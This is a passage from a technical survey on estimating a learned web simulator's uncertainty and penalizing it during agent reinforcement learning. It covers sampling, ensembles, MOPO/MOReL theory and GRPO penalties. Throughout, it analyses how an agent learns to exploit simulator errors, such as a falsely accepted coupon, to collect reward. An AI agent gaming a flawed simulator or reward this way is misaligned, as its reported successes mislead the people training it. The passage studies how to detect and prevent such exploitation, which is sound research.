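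Having a model read a question again with the options reordered can give a better uncertainty estimate than the entropy of a single reading. *One Model, Two Precisions* (Khan and T, 2026) tested this with two small Qwen models on 8,398 multiple-choice questions, shifting the options by one place for the second reading. The uncertainty score was one minus the probability that the model gave its original answer on the second reading. On held-out questions, this score had an AUROC of 0.732 for the smaller model and 0.809 for the larger, compared with 0.682 and 0.767 for the entropy of the original reading, which needs no second reading. Leaving the options in place and using a copy of the model with weights rounded to six bits for the second reading was no better than entropy (0.684 and 0.766). On the smaller model, the rounded copy's score ranked questions much as entropy did, with a rank correlation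 of 0.83, compared with 0.47 for shifted options.

Shifted options also helped where the model was confident. In the most confident third of the smaller model's answers, 29.5% were wrong, and the shifted-option score had an AUROC of 0.755, against 0.673 for entropy. A web simulator that begins with a label such as "accepted" or "rejected" could use the same test by reordering the labels in its prompt. The gain might be smaller in a stronger simulator, but large models can also be sensitive to order. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, shuffled the options of 48 graduate-level science questions and found that GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same under every order on only 56% of them.

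Paraphrases work in a similar way. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues, 2026) compared the semantic entropy of five answers to paraphrased questions with that of five repeated samples. On trivia questions, resampling had the higher AUROC with Llama 3 8B (0.731, against 0.705 for paraphrasing), but paraphrasing had the higher AUROC with Gemma 3 27B (0.761, against 0.636 for resampling). The paper calls variation between paraphrases input ambiguity, whereas *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) calls it epistemic uncertainty. For a penalty, the label "epistemic" is misleading, since a simulator can lack the same knowledge under every paraphrase.

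If the prompt also contains recorded examples of pages, actions and results, the designer can retrieve a different selection for each member, which varies the evidence as well as the wording. One selection may include a rejected coupon while another contains only successful ones, so the members' predictions can reasonably differ. The members still share the same weights and archive, so if nobody recorded a rejected coupon, every selection supports the same mistaken prediction that a coupon will be accepted. Members may also disagree because retrieval gave one of them an irrelevant example from another shop.

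### Adapters, dropout and saved checkpoints

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) give each ensemble member different weights without copying the model. Member k keeps each large weight matrix W fixed and adds a trained correction, giving W + B_k A_k, where B_k is tall and thin and A_k is short and wide. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, each correction has 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the matrix's 16.8 million. The members usually differ in their random starting values and in the order of the fine-tuning examples. They share the base model's pretraining and normally the same fine-tuning data, so they tend to share errors from either source.

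In *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026) break each weight matrix into fixed directions. Ensemble members differ only in how strongly they weight each direction and in the bias term, where the layer has one. Sixteen members add about 0.2% to the parameters of LLaMA-2-7B. Turkoglu and colleagues report performance comparable to an ensemble of separate models on classification tasks.

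Adapters look much less diverse when compared with models that share no training. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained families of small character-level models, some from scratch and some that branched off a common run. Their fitted curve predicts that members lose about 63% of the spread between independent models if they branch halfway through training, and 82% if they branch with only a tenth of training left. Pairs of LoRA adapters had a quarter to half the spread of fully trained branches from the same checkpoint. Since that checkpoint was five eighths of the way through training, the adapters kept perhaps 8% to 15% of the independent spread. Mühlematter and colleagues had earlier found good diversity in LoRA ensembles, but Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that the comparison was with models fine-tuned from one shared backbone.

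Fine-tuning a simulator on web pages differs from continuing a run on the same data, and the new data may make the ensemble members differ more. The results of Taparia and colleagues give little reason to expect this, however. Their five adapters, trained with different random seeds on each dataset's training questions, had AUROCs of 0.499 and 0.498 on the trivia questions, which is chance. On school mathematics the adapters reached 0.598 with Llama, higher than paraphrases or repeated samples, but 0.500 with Gemma. The mathematics figures are weak evidence because the researchers graded answers by how much their wording overlapped with a reference answer. Their method also used only each adapter's top answer. If five adapters give the discount probabilities between 0.55 and 0.95 of being accepted, all five output "accepted" and the semantic entropy is zero, although the mutual information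 is not.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried to make the ensemble members differ more by adding a term to the training loss that rewards diversity. The spread grew, but the individual members got worse, which largely cancelled the benefit.

Saved checkpoints from a single training run require no extra training. They share the data, the starting weights and all updates before the earliest checkpoint, and differ only in how long they were trained. The branching results suggest that late checkpoints will share most of their errors. Early ones differ more, but partly because they are less accurate, so they may disagree about pages that the finished simulator predicts correctly.

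Dropout switches off a random part of the network on each pass, so each pass acts as a slightly different member. The members still share trained weights, so they also share any mistake that persists when parts are switched off. According to Turkoglu and colleagues, dropout often underestimates uncertainty and leaves predictions overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. Stronger perturbation can also fail. When Khan and T rounded weights to three bits, the damaged copy disagreed most with the original's confident answers, whether right or wrong, and one disagreement score fell to an AUROC of 0.410, which is worse than guessing.

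### Unrelated models

A designer can also borrow models that other companies have already trained. Data, starting weights and training methods all vary, although the models will have read much of the same internet. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, define two quantities from a similarity score between answers:

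AU = 1 − (average similarity among the model's own answers)

TU = 1 − (average similarity between its answers and those of all the models).

Epistemic uncertainty is TU − AU. Suppose the simulator always shows a discount, two other models show one too, and two more show an "expired" message. If similarity is 1 for the same outcome and 0 otherwise, AU is 0 and TU is 0.4, so all of the uncertainty is epistemic.

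Hamidieh and colleagues compared uncertainty estimates based on ten answers per question from one model with estimates based on two answers from each of five unrelated models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Over all datasets combined, the mixed ensemble raised the AUROC from 0.707 to 0.746. The gain was 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, and 0.13 on translation. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest AU, wrong answers still had higher cross-model disagreement than right ones. Replacing the unrelated models with noisy copies of the same model gave smaller gains. The tests used only 100 questions per dataset, so results for any one dataset are rough.

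Adding models can also make the uncertainty estimate worse. Llama was the most accurate of the five on school mathematics, and adding the others lowered its AUROC from 0.727 to 0.626. Hamidieh and colleagues suggest that disagreement with weaker models causes such drops. A web simulator is especially vulnerable to this problem. If it has correctly learned that a certain shop takes payment before the address, general-purpose models that predict the usual order will all disagree with it. The penalty then falls on the site-specific predictions that the designer trained the simulator to make.

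The errors of unrelated models are also correlated. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% of the time on the larger, where it would give 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they shared neither. A designer who picks the five best available models therefore also picks models that make similar mistakes.

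*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between people's errors is usually 0.1 to 0.3, even though surprising events would make any group of forecasters err together. If all pairs of models have the same error correlation r, averaging K models is equivalent to averaging K/(1 + (K − 1)r) independent ones. With r = 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and five to only slightly more. Ding found shared mistakes on harder questions too. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both erred, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 15 cases (67%), compared with an expected 31%.

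These findings qualify the result of Tan and colleagues that different models rarely share self-consistent errors. Their questions allowed many wrong answers, but a coupon field, like a multiple-choice question, allows few. If the only outcomes are "accepted" and "rejected", two wrong models must agree, so the value of a second model depends on how often both are wrong on the same pages. Suppose the simulator errs on 100 pages. A second model that errs independently on 20% of pages will contradict it on about 80 of them. If the second model errs on 60 of those 100, it will contradict the simulator on only 40.

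### The cost of a training run

A training run with 1,000 tasks, 8 rollouts per task and 10 steps per rollout needs 80,000 simulator calls. Drawing ten samples at each step would take 800,000 calls, and getting one prediction from each of five models at each step would take 400,000.

A language model that predicts only the changes to a page processes far more text than it generates, so the number of calls is a poor measure of the compute used. While processing a prompt, the model stores intermediate results for each token in a cache. Ten samples from the same prompt can share this cache, so the model processes the page once and generates ten continuations. A different prompt usually can't share it, because the stored results for each token depend on all the tokens before it. If the designer rewords the first line, the model must process the whole page again. Placing the page first and the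 varying part last avoids this. Reordering a list of outcome labels at the end then adds a few dozen tokens of processing per step. Adapters, dropout masks and other models generally have to process the page separately, because they change the computation that fills the cache.

The ensemble can also have one member write the page and the others compute the probability they would have given each token. This is faster than having every member write a page, because a model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once but must generate them one by one. Unrelated models may divide text into different tokens, so the designer should compare the probability of the whole outcome phrase. The method needs probabilities for supplied text, which many closed models don't provide. It also shows only how likely the other members were to generate this page, not what they would have predicted instead.

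The table assumes 4,000-token pages, 200-token descriptions of changes, models of equal size, and output tokens that cost five times as much as input tokens.

| Method | Predictions written | Tokens read (millions) | Tokens written (millions) | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prediction | 80,000 | 320 | 16 | 1 |
| Ten samples, shared cache | 800,000 | 320 | 160 | 2.8 |
| Ten prompts, no shared cache | 800,000 | 3,200 | 160 | 10 |
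| Five models, one prediction each | 400,000 | 1,600 | 80 | 5 |
| One prediction, scored by four other models | 80,000 | 1,664 | 16 | 4.4 |

Ten samples take less compute here than five models, despite needing twice as many calls. If the simulator writes out full pages of 4,000 tokens, however, ten samples take 8.5 times as much compute as one prediction, compared with 5 times for five models and 2.3 times for scoring by four other models. These figures exclude training the ensemble members and comparing the samples with one another. Ten samples form 45 pairs, so a judge model that compared every pair would make 3.6 million comparisons over the run.

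### Checking only some of the pages

A designer can run the other four models only on pages where a signal that takes little compute, such as the entropy of the outcome label, is high. If the entropy exceeds a threshold on 20% of steps, each of the four models needs to predict 16,000 pages, and the run takes 144,000 calls instead of 400,000.

Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this on question answering in *Verify when Uncertain*. They drew ten answers to each question from one model and measured how much the answers disagreed. They accepted the answer if disagreement was very low and rejected it if disagreement was very high. For questions in between, they drew ten answers from a second model and compared the two sets. If the first model has N_t parameters, the second has N_v, and a share p of questions goes to the second, the method uses about pN_v/N_t more compute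 than sampling from the first model alone. In a web rollout, a verifier a tenth the size of the simulator, used on half the pages, would add about 5%.

Calling Llama-3-70B as the verifier on every question raised the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.10. Xue and colleagues had to call it on 72% to 87% of questions to keep 95% of that gain, and on 40% to 49% to keep 70%. These savings are modest, and using a small verifier may save more compute than calling a large one selectively.

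Uncertainty estimates and calls to a larger model compete for the same compute budget. When Khan and T sent doubtful questions from their smaller model to the larger one, shifting the answer options was the best way to choose the questions for a given number sent. Once they counted the extra computation this required, it worked better to choose by entropy, which needed none, and send more questions. Sending questions to a larger model also improves accuracy only if that model does better on them. Ding simulated a system that passed low-agreement questions to GPT-4.1. The system answered at most 36% correctly, while the mid-sized GPT-4.1 mini alone answered 40%. The larger model was more consistent on these questions but no more accurate.

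Xue and colleagues skip the second model when the first agrees with itself. This is a more basic problem for a training penalty, because Hamidieh and colleagues found that cross-model disagreement is most informative in those cases. If the first model always predicts that the coupon works, it would never trigger the check, and training would steer the agent towards such pages.

The designer could instead check only the pages in rollouts that the judge accepts. With a reward of 1 or 0 at the end, an over-optimistic error can earn reward only in those rollouts. If the judge accepts 30% of rollouts, checking all their pages takes 24,000 steps rather than 80,000, regardless of the simulator's confidence. This works for a penalty, which the designer can apply after the rollout ends, but not for a stopping rule, which has to act during it. It also misses valid coupons that the simulator wrongly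 rejects. Checking a small random sample of the remaining pages would show how often that happens.

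## Theory: when a penalty or a stopping rule protects the policy

Sampling, ensembles and selective checks each give an uncertainty u for a predicted page. In offline reinforcement learning, a policy learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and can't try anything new in the real environment. Researchers in that field were the first to study whether lowering the reward where u is high protects the agent, and they proved that it does under a condition that the uncertainty signals for language models don't meet.

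### From prediction error to a penalty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, start from the gap between a policy's return (its total reward) in the simulator and its return in reality. Imagine a rollout that uses the simulator for its first j steps and the real site afterwards. Raising j one step at a time turns a fully real rollout into a fully simulated one, so the whole gap is the sum of the changes along the way. Let V(s) be the return that the policy would earn on the real site from state s onward. Replacing one real transition with a simulated one changes the expected return by

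G(s, a) = E_sim[V(s′)] − E_real[V(s′)],

where s′ is the next state. Adding these up gives

J_sim(π) − J_real(π) = E_sim[Σ_t γ^(t+1) G(s_t, a_t)].

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, and it can be 1 for a web task with a step limit. The overconfident simulator gives the price discount a probability of 0.97, but the true share is 0.40. If the purchase succeeds only with the price discount, G for the click on "Apply" is 0.97 − 0.40 = 0.57.

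Nobody can compute G during training, because V depends on the real site, so Yu and colleagues replace it with an upper bound, c·d(s, a). The term d is the total variation distance between the simulated and real next-state distributions, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of outcomes. For the coupon, d is also 0.57. The constant c reflects how much future reward is at stake. If a task gives a reward of up to 1 at every step and γ is 0.99, c is 100. If the only reward is 0 or 1 at the end, c can be 1.

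Now suppose that the designer has an estimate u that is at least as large as d for every state and action. With λ = γc, the agent trains on the reward

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a).

The penalized return J_pen(π) of any policy is then at most its real return, so errors in the simulator can't make a policy look better than it is. The trained policy π̂ has the highest penalized return, and comparing it with any other policy π gives

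J_real(π̂) ≥ J_real(π) − 2λ E_sim[Σ_t γ^t u(s_t, a_t)],

where the sum follows the rollouts of π. The factor of 2 appears because the simulator may underrate π by as much as λ times the summed uncertainty, and the penalty then subtracts the same amount again. If λ = 1 and the honest search for cheaper headphones succeeds 70% of the time with a total uncertainty of 0.05, the trained policy must succeed at least 60% of the time on the real site.

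The guarantee holds only if u bounds the true error everywhere. Yu and colleagues assume this in the proof, but their working algorithm sets u to the largest standard deviation that any ensemble member predicts. They acknowledge that this choice has no theoretical guarantee, and leave λ for the user to tune.

Entropy also fails the condition. The overconfident coupon prediction has an entropy of 0.13 nats and a true error of 0.57, so λ would have to be about 4.4 for the penalty to be as large as the error. With that λ, a step with two equally likely outcomes would incur a penalty of about 3 even though the simulator predicts their probabilities exactly, in a task where the reward is only 1.

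### Sending unknown steps to a dead end

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) divides all state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known if the designer can guarantee that the model's total variation error there is at most α. On known pairs, the simulated rollout proceeds as usual. Any unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, which the policy can't leave and where it receives a reward of −κ at every step.

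Their main theorem sets κ to the largest possible reward, R_max. If the simulator starts rollouts from the right distribution of states, every policy satisfies

J_pess(π) ≤ J_real(π) + 2γR_max α/(1 − γ)²,

where J_pess is the return in the modified simulator. The pessimistic return can therefore exceed the real one only slightly. It can fall far below, because the bound in the other direction has an additional term of 2R_max/(1 − γ) × E[γ^T], where T is the time at which the policy first reaches an unknown pair. A policy that reaches one early may look much worse than it is. For a ten-step web task that pays 0 or 1 at the end, the same reasoning limits the overestimate to about 10α, or 0.10 if α is 1%.

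In the algorithm that Kidambi and colleagues ran, a state-action pair is unknown when the largest disagreement between any two of four models exceeds a threshold. This test substitutes for the guarantee, as in *MOPO*, and it misses any error that all four models share. Even in theory, a pair can be labeled unknown when the model is accurate there, because the label applies whenever the designer can't show that the model is accurate.

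Yu and colleagues argue that a gradual penalty has an advantage over HALT because it lets the policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. For example, a web agent could click through an unfamiliar cookie notice and continue shopping.

*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that stopping a rollout and giving it no further reward is equivalent to sending it to a HALT state with a reward of zero. This is pessimistic if zero is the worst possible outcome. But if the designer also gives a small negative reward for each action, an agent that cannot complete its task can get a higher return by going to a page the world model is uncertain about, because that ends the rollout.

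### Errors over ten pages

If each predicted page has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a ten-page rollout has a 0.95^10, or about 60%, chance of having no errors. At thirty pages, the chance falls to 21%. With a 1% error rate per page, a ten-page rollout has no errors 90% of the time.

The 60% chance that the whole rollout matches also limits the error in the simulated success rate. If the simulator and the real site agree on each page with probability 0.95, and the same judge grades both rollouts, their success rates differ by at most 40 percentage points. The gap can be much smaller, because many errors don't affect the outcome. Errors also aren't independent in practice. For example, once the simulator wrongly logs the agent out, every later page may be wrong too.

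Errors compound more severely when a task gives a reward at every step, since an early error can affect all later rewards. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which develops a theory of when an agent can rely on a world model, bounds the gap in this case by H(H − 1)/2 times the error rate, for H steps with rewards of up to 1 each. At a 5% error rate and ten steps, the bound is 2.25 out of a possible 10.

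One remedy is to simulate fewer steps. *WoVR* (2026), which trains robot policies in a learned video simulator, starts some rollouts near states where the current policy has failed. When a rollout starts at the beginning of a task, early simulation errors can lead to a success that would never happen on the robot. Someone training a web agent could similarly start rollouts from a recorded cart page. If three pages remain to be predicted, all three are correct 86% of the time.

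### One reward at the end

*MOPO* subtracts uncertainty from a reward at every step. When the only reward is the judge's R at the end, the designer can combine it with uncertainty in several ways:

- subtract the summed uncertainty, giving R − λΣ_t u_t;
- multiply by accumulated trust, giving R × Π_t (1 − u_t), if u_t is the estimated chance that page t is wrong;
- mask the doubtful steps, so that the training update ignores the actions that led to them;
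- cut the rollout at the first page where u_t passes a threshold.

Take a coupon rollout with four predicted pages, where u is 0.5 for the discount and 0.02 for each of the others. An honest search takes twelve pages with u = 0.05 each. With λ = 1, a threshold of 0.3 and a reward of 0 for cut rollouts, the agent trains on these rewards:

| Rollout | Subtract | Multiply | Mask | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
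| Coupon, judged a success | 0.44 | 0.47 | 1 for the three unmasked actions | 0 |
| Honest search, succeeds | 0.40 | 0.54 | 1 | 1 |
| Honest search, fails | −0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting each page's uncertainty from the reward ranks the coupon rollout above the successful search, because the search's many small uncertainties add up to more than the coupon's single large one. Subtraction therefore also penalizes longer rollouts. Multiplying the reward by each page's probability of being right reverses the ranking. If the errors are independent, the product of these probabilities is the probability that every page is right, so twelve pages with 5% uncertainty each have a 54% chance of all being right. Multiplication also keeps rewards between 0 and 1. But a failed rollout earns 0 whatever its uncertainty, so multiplication can't correct a simulator that wrongly rejects valid coupons.

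Masking also leaves false credit in place when the only reward comes at the end, because every action in a successful rollout gets credit for the success. If training ignores only the click on "Apply", the agent still gets full credit for opening the coupon field and typing the code, so it learns most of the bad habit anyway. To remove the false credit, training has to withhold the reward from all the actions that led to the doubtful page.

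Choosing λ is difficult even for a single uncertain page. Suppose a rollout draws the discount at the step with an entropy of 0.80 nats and earns a reward of 1, while an honest path is worth 0.5 on average and passes only through certain pages. The penalty makes the honest path preferable when

1 − 0.80λ < 0.5,

so λ must exceed 0.625. (Averaged over all draws, with a discount 70% of the time, the coupon is worth 0.7 and a λ of 0.25 is enough.) If the honest path has a total entropy of 0.30, λ must exceed 1. If its total is above 0.80, raising λ only makes the coupon look better by comparison.

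### What a cut rollout earns

Suppose rollouts cut by the stopping rule get a reward of 0, and the rule wrongly fires on 3% of accurate pages. An accurately simulated twelve-page search then finishes without being cut 69% of the time, so a policy that succeeds on 70% of real attempts appears to succeed on 49%. The coupon page, where the world model is overconfident, never triggers the rule and keeps its reward. If the designer discards cut rollouts instead, accurately simulated searches lose no reward on average, but the agent also has no reason to avoid pages where the world model is uncertain.

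Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, tested a way of discarding rollouts that works when each rollout gets a single judgment of success. They trained robot policies in a video simulator that starts each prediction from random noise. Whenever the judge accepted a rollout, they replayed the same actions with fresh noise and dropped the rollout if the judge rejected the replay. Across four sets of unseen tasks, the average success rate was 52.3% with this check and 49.4% without it. After the simulator had also trained on ten demonstrations per task set, the rates were 57.1% and 54.5%. The gain was largest, at 5 to 6 points, on the set with the longest tasks, which fits the idea that noise accumulates over a rollout.

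The replay checks whether two samples agree, so it also misses errors that the simulator makes consistently. If the simulator wrongly grants a discount with probability 0.97, the false success survives the replay 97% of the time. The replay also discards valid successes when the outcome is truly random. Suppose 40% of coupons work and the simulator reproduces this rate exactly. Of every 100 rollouts, 40 succeed, but only 16 of those pass the replay, while all 60 failures are kept. The coupon's apparent success rate drops from 40% to 21% (16 of 76). Replay is harder to apply to web tasks because the second simulated page may not contain the button that the recorded action clicks.

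The designer can also estimate the reward a rollout would have earned after it was cut off. Zhu and colleagues show that if this estimate is off by at most ω, the error bound for the whole rollout grows by ω. The bound requires a known ω, and they apply this requirement to both learned value estimates and scores from a language model.

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) shows how badly such estimates can go wrong. Methods like *MOPO* use rollouts of a few steps and rely on a value network (a model that predicts future reward) to estimate the reward after that. Some states can appear only at the last step of a rollout. Training uses the network's values for those states but never corrects them, so the policy learns to seek out the states that the network overvalues.

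Sims and colleagues separated this problem from errors in the dynamics model by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics, which makes every uncertainty penalty zero. On one walking task, the strongest earlier method's score fell from 87.7 to 7.2, on a scale where 100 is expert level. In a toy environment, correcting the values of 0.4% of the states visited was enough to restore learning. They conclude that uncertainty penalties had been working partly by accident, because predictions also tend to be uncertain for states at the edge of reach, and they recommend using the lowest estimate from several value networks. A web agent that learns only from complete rollouts and a final judgment avoids the problem, but a stopping rule that fills in missing rewards with a learned estimate brings it back.

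### Penalties inside a group of rollouts

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Wang and colleagues also used, has the agent attempt each task several times. It compares each rollout's reward R_i with the others in the group:

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Training makes the actions in a rollout more likely if this advantage A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative. Most studies of penalties under this formula concern answer length, but an uncertainty penalty enters the reward the same way.

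If every rollout in a group succeeds, λ has no effect on the advantages. Subtracting the mean removes the shared reward of 1, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ, as *APR* (2026) shows for a length penalty. Two successful rollouts with total uncertainties of 0.10 and 0.12 get advantages of +1 and −1 whether λ is 0.1 or 10. A trivial difference in uncertainty then has as much influence as the difference between success and failure. If the penalty also applies to failures, the same happens when every rollout fails, and the agent learns to fail on familiar pages.

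A penalty can also make training discourage a correct rollout. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example with three correct answers out of six. A length penalty changes the rewards from 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 to 0.73, 0.60, 0.20, 0, 0, 0, and the advantage of the third correct answer falls from 1 to −0.17. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that this can happen whenever a correctness reward is combined with other terms. Advantages in a group sum to zero, so if 15 of 16 rollouts succeed, some of the 15 are likely to fall below the average. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) limits the penalty so that a fully correct answer of average length never gets a negative advantage. The equivalent rule for web rollouts would protect a successful rollout with average uncertainty.

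If a penalty applies only to successful rollouts, failures in the group make it harsher. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) traces this to the group average, which counts each failure's penalty as zero. When half the rollouts succeed, the average penalty is half that of a typical success. Comparing the penalties of successful rollouts only with one another avoids this.

In the coupon example, normalization does not change the threshold for λ. Suppose four rollouts in a group of eight draw the discount, while two of the other four complete the honest search. At λ = 0.5, each coupon rollout has a reward of 0.60, which is above the group average of 0.55, so training still encourages the coupon. At λ = 1, its reward is 0.20, which is below the average of 0.35, so training discourages it. But if all eight rollouts use the coupon and have the same entropy, their rewards are equal, so there is no training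 signal at any λ. The penalty therefore has to take effect before the agent settles on the exploit, while some rollouts still attempt the honest search.

Dividing by the standard deviation causes part of this problem. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a variant that omits this step but makes updates noisier. Without the division, λ keeps its effect in groups where every rollout succeeds. However, λ still can't help when all eight rollouts take the same exploit, because their rewards remain equal.

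### Comparing decisions instead of pages

A penalty treats a large prediction error as worse than a small one. Zhu and colleagues prove that the size of an error doesn't determine whether it leads to a bad decision.

Zhu and colleagues show that an arbitrarily small simulator error can reverse an agent's choice. Suppose a purchase succeeds 50% of the time at shop A and 49% at shop B, but the simulator gives 50% and 51%. An agent that trusts the simulator picks shop B because of a two-point error. However, this mistake lowers the success rate by only one percentage point, and in general a small total error can cause only a small loss.

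A simulator can make large errors that do no harm. Suppose it shows the wrong advertising banner on every page, but the banner affects nothing. The total variation distance from the real page is 1, the maximum, yet every policy earns the same return in both worlds. A penalty based on the distance between whole pages would subtract 10 from a ten-page rollout. This supports measuring uncertainty on an outcome label or a few chosen fields instead of the whole page.

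Zhu and colleagues propose comparing the predicted benefit of a decision with the error that could overturn it. For a reference policy π_0 and a candidate π_1,

J_real(π_1) − J_real(π_0) ≥ J_sim(π_1) − J_sim(π_0) − ε(π_1) − ε(π_0),

where ε(π) bounds the simulator's error in the return of π. The agent adopts the candidate only if the right-hand side is positive. Suppose the simulator predicts 97% success for the coupon policy and 50% for the honest search, with error bounds of 0.57 and 0.05. The right-hand side is 0.47 − 0.62 = −0.15, so the agent stays with the search. A negative result doesn't show that the candidate is worse, only that someone should check it in reality. If an agent applies such a test at every page and otherwise follows the reference policy, its expected real return can't fall below the reference's.

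The rule still requires an estimate of ε, which takes real data. One method measures the simulator's error on a set of past comparisons and adds a safety margin to the uncertainty score. This gives a chosen error rate for new comparisons of the same kind. During training, new comparisons are no longer of the same kind, because the agent keeps producing new policies and favors those that the simulator overrates. Another method covers any number of comparisons chosen along the way, but its proof requires a finite world in which the designer can sample every state and action repeatedly, which is impossible on the web. The number of samples required also grows with the inverse square of the advantage, so confirming an advantage of 5 points takes about four times as many samples as confirming one of 10.

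Logs of failures on real sites can't replace these checks. Suppose an agent considers only checking out at full price or trying the coupon, and never considers searching for a cheaper pair. The simulator predicts that both options fail, so the agent checks out at full price and fails every time. The simulator caused the failure if the coupon would have worked, but the agent's narrow range of options caused it if only a search would have worked. The logs are identical in both cases, so collecting more of them wouldn't reveal the cause.

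Zhu and colleagues prove this for a general version of the example. When the total loss is c, any method that uses only such logs to estimate the agent's share of it can be wrong by at least c/2. A designer therefore can't tell from a penalized agent's failures alone whether to change λ, retrain the simulator or improve the agent. Trying the coupon on the real site would show whether the simulator was wrong about it.

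### Confident errors and unfamiliar pages

The guarantee in *MOPO* weakens in a predictable way when u is too small. Let e(s, a) be the amount by which the true error d exceeds u, or zero if it doesn't. The same derivation then gives

J_real(π) ≥ J_pen(π) − λ E_sim[Σ_t γ^t e(s_t, a_t)].

The shortfall matters only on pages that the trained policy visits, and training changes which pages those are. Suppose a simulated shop contains 100 errors that produce false successes, and the uncertainty signal catches 95 of them. An agent that explores widely will eventually find some of the other five. Rollouts through those errors keep their full reward, so the agent repeats them, and by the end of training most of its successes may come from errors that the signal misses. A test on pages from ordinary browsing would still show that the signal catches 95% of errors, so the designer needs to repeat the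 test on pages from the current policy's successful rollouts.

A penalty works as intended when the uncertainty signal responds to the model's errors. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) applied *MOPO*'s penalty to a simulated four-legged robot with several values of λ. Without a penalty, the policy earned more reward in the learned model and visited more uncertain states. As λ rose, the gap between the policy's returns in the learned model and the reference simulation shrank. The reward in the learned model also fell, so the smaller gap alone doesn't show that the policy improved.

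A penalty can also fail in the opposite way, by keeping the agent from useful actions because they are unfamiliar. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained offline methods on rewards that were zero everywhere, random, or the negative of the true reward. The policies still did well on many benchmark datasets, sometimes better than policies trained on the true reward. Li and colleagues prove that sufficiently pessimistic methods, including *MOPO* and *MOReL*, behave as if constrained to stay within the recorded data. If the recordings mostly show sensible behaviour, staying close to them produces sensible behaviour whatever the reward.

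Keeping a web agent near recorded behaviour could help or hurt. If a shop's recorded sessions nearly all end in a purchase at full price, a heavily penalized agent will tend to buy at full price even when the task sets a $45 limit. Improvements also become harder to interpret, since the penalty may help by keeping the agent near recorded behaviour rather than by detecting false pages. Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a comparison. If a penalized web agent does almost as well with random rewards, its success probably doesn't come from the penalty's ability to find simulator errors.

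Kidambi and colleagues show that some of this loss is unavoidable. In some environments, the best policy needs actions that are missing from the data, and no method that learns from the data alone can match that policy.

For example, suppose the shop has a price filter that no recorded session used. Using the filter succeeds 90% of the time on the real site, and the simulator predicts this correctly, but with a total uncertainty of 0.60. Scrolling through the results succeeds 50% of the time, with an uncertainty of 0.05. The agent prefers the filter only if λ is below 0.73, and blocking the coupon required a λ above 0.625, so only values between the two achieve both. If the filter's uncertainty is 0.80, the same as the coupon's, λ must be below 0.53 and no value achieves both. Recording a few real sessions that use the filter, and training the simulator on them, could lower the filter's uncertainty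 enough for some values of λ to work again.

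## Experiments in control and games

The theory shows what a penalty achieves if the uncertainty estimate is good enough. Researchers in robot control and games have tested whether estimates are good enough in practice. In most of these tests, a physics engine stands in for the real world. The researchers record data from the engine, fit a small neural network to it, train a policy inside that network, and then score the policy in the engine.

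### Short rollouts and the first penalties

MBPO (Janner et al., 2019) keeps rollouts short so that model errors have little time to accumulate. It starts each rollout from a recorded state, runs the model for a few steps and trains the policy on the result. The policy can still exploit a bad prediction at the first step. An agent that keeps acting in the real environment will visit the states it wrongly favoured and collect data that corrects the model, but an agent with a fixed dataset can't do this.

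Yu and colleagues added their penalty to MBPO to create MOPO, then compared the two methods on D4RL, a public collection of recorded data in which simulated robots run, hop and walk. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. MOPO had the higher average on 11 of 12 datasets, but results varied widely between random seeds. On walking data from a half-trained policy, MOPO scored 17.8 with a standard deviation of 19.3, and MBPO scored 12.7. On one hopping dataset that included expert data, MOPO scored 23.7, MBPO scored 56.0, and a policy that imitated the recorded actions scored 111.9.

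They also compared different penalties on four tasks. Two reward the behaviour in the recordings. The other two require new behaviour, with a "cheetah" robot that only runs in the recordings having to jump, and a four-legged "ant" that ran straight ahead having to turn 30 degrees. The table gives average returns and standard deviations over six seeds.

| Penalty | Cheetah runs | Walker walks | Cheetah jumps | Ant turns |
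|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,409 ± 429 | 1,421 ± 359 | −981 ± 5,625 | 19 ± 49 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 6,449 ± 115 | 1,924 ± 752 | 3,577 ± 461 | 2,256 ± 288 |
| Learned variance | 6,406 ± 35 | 1,916 ± 611 | 4,017 ± 144 | 2,531 ± 137 |
| True prediction error | 6,984 ± 148 | not run | 3,819 ± 136 | not run |

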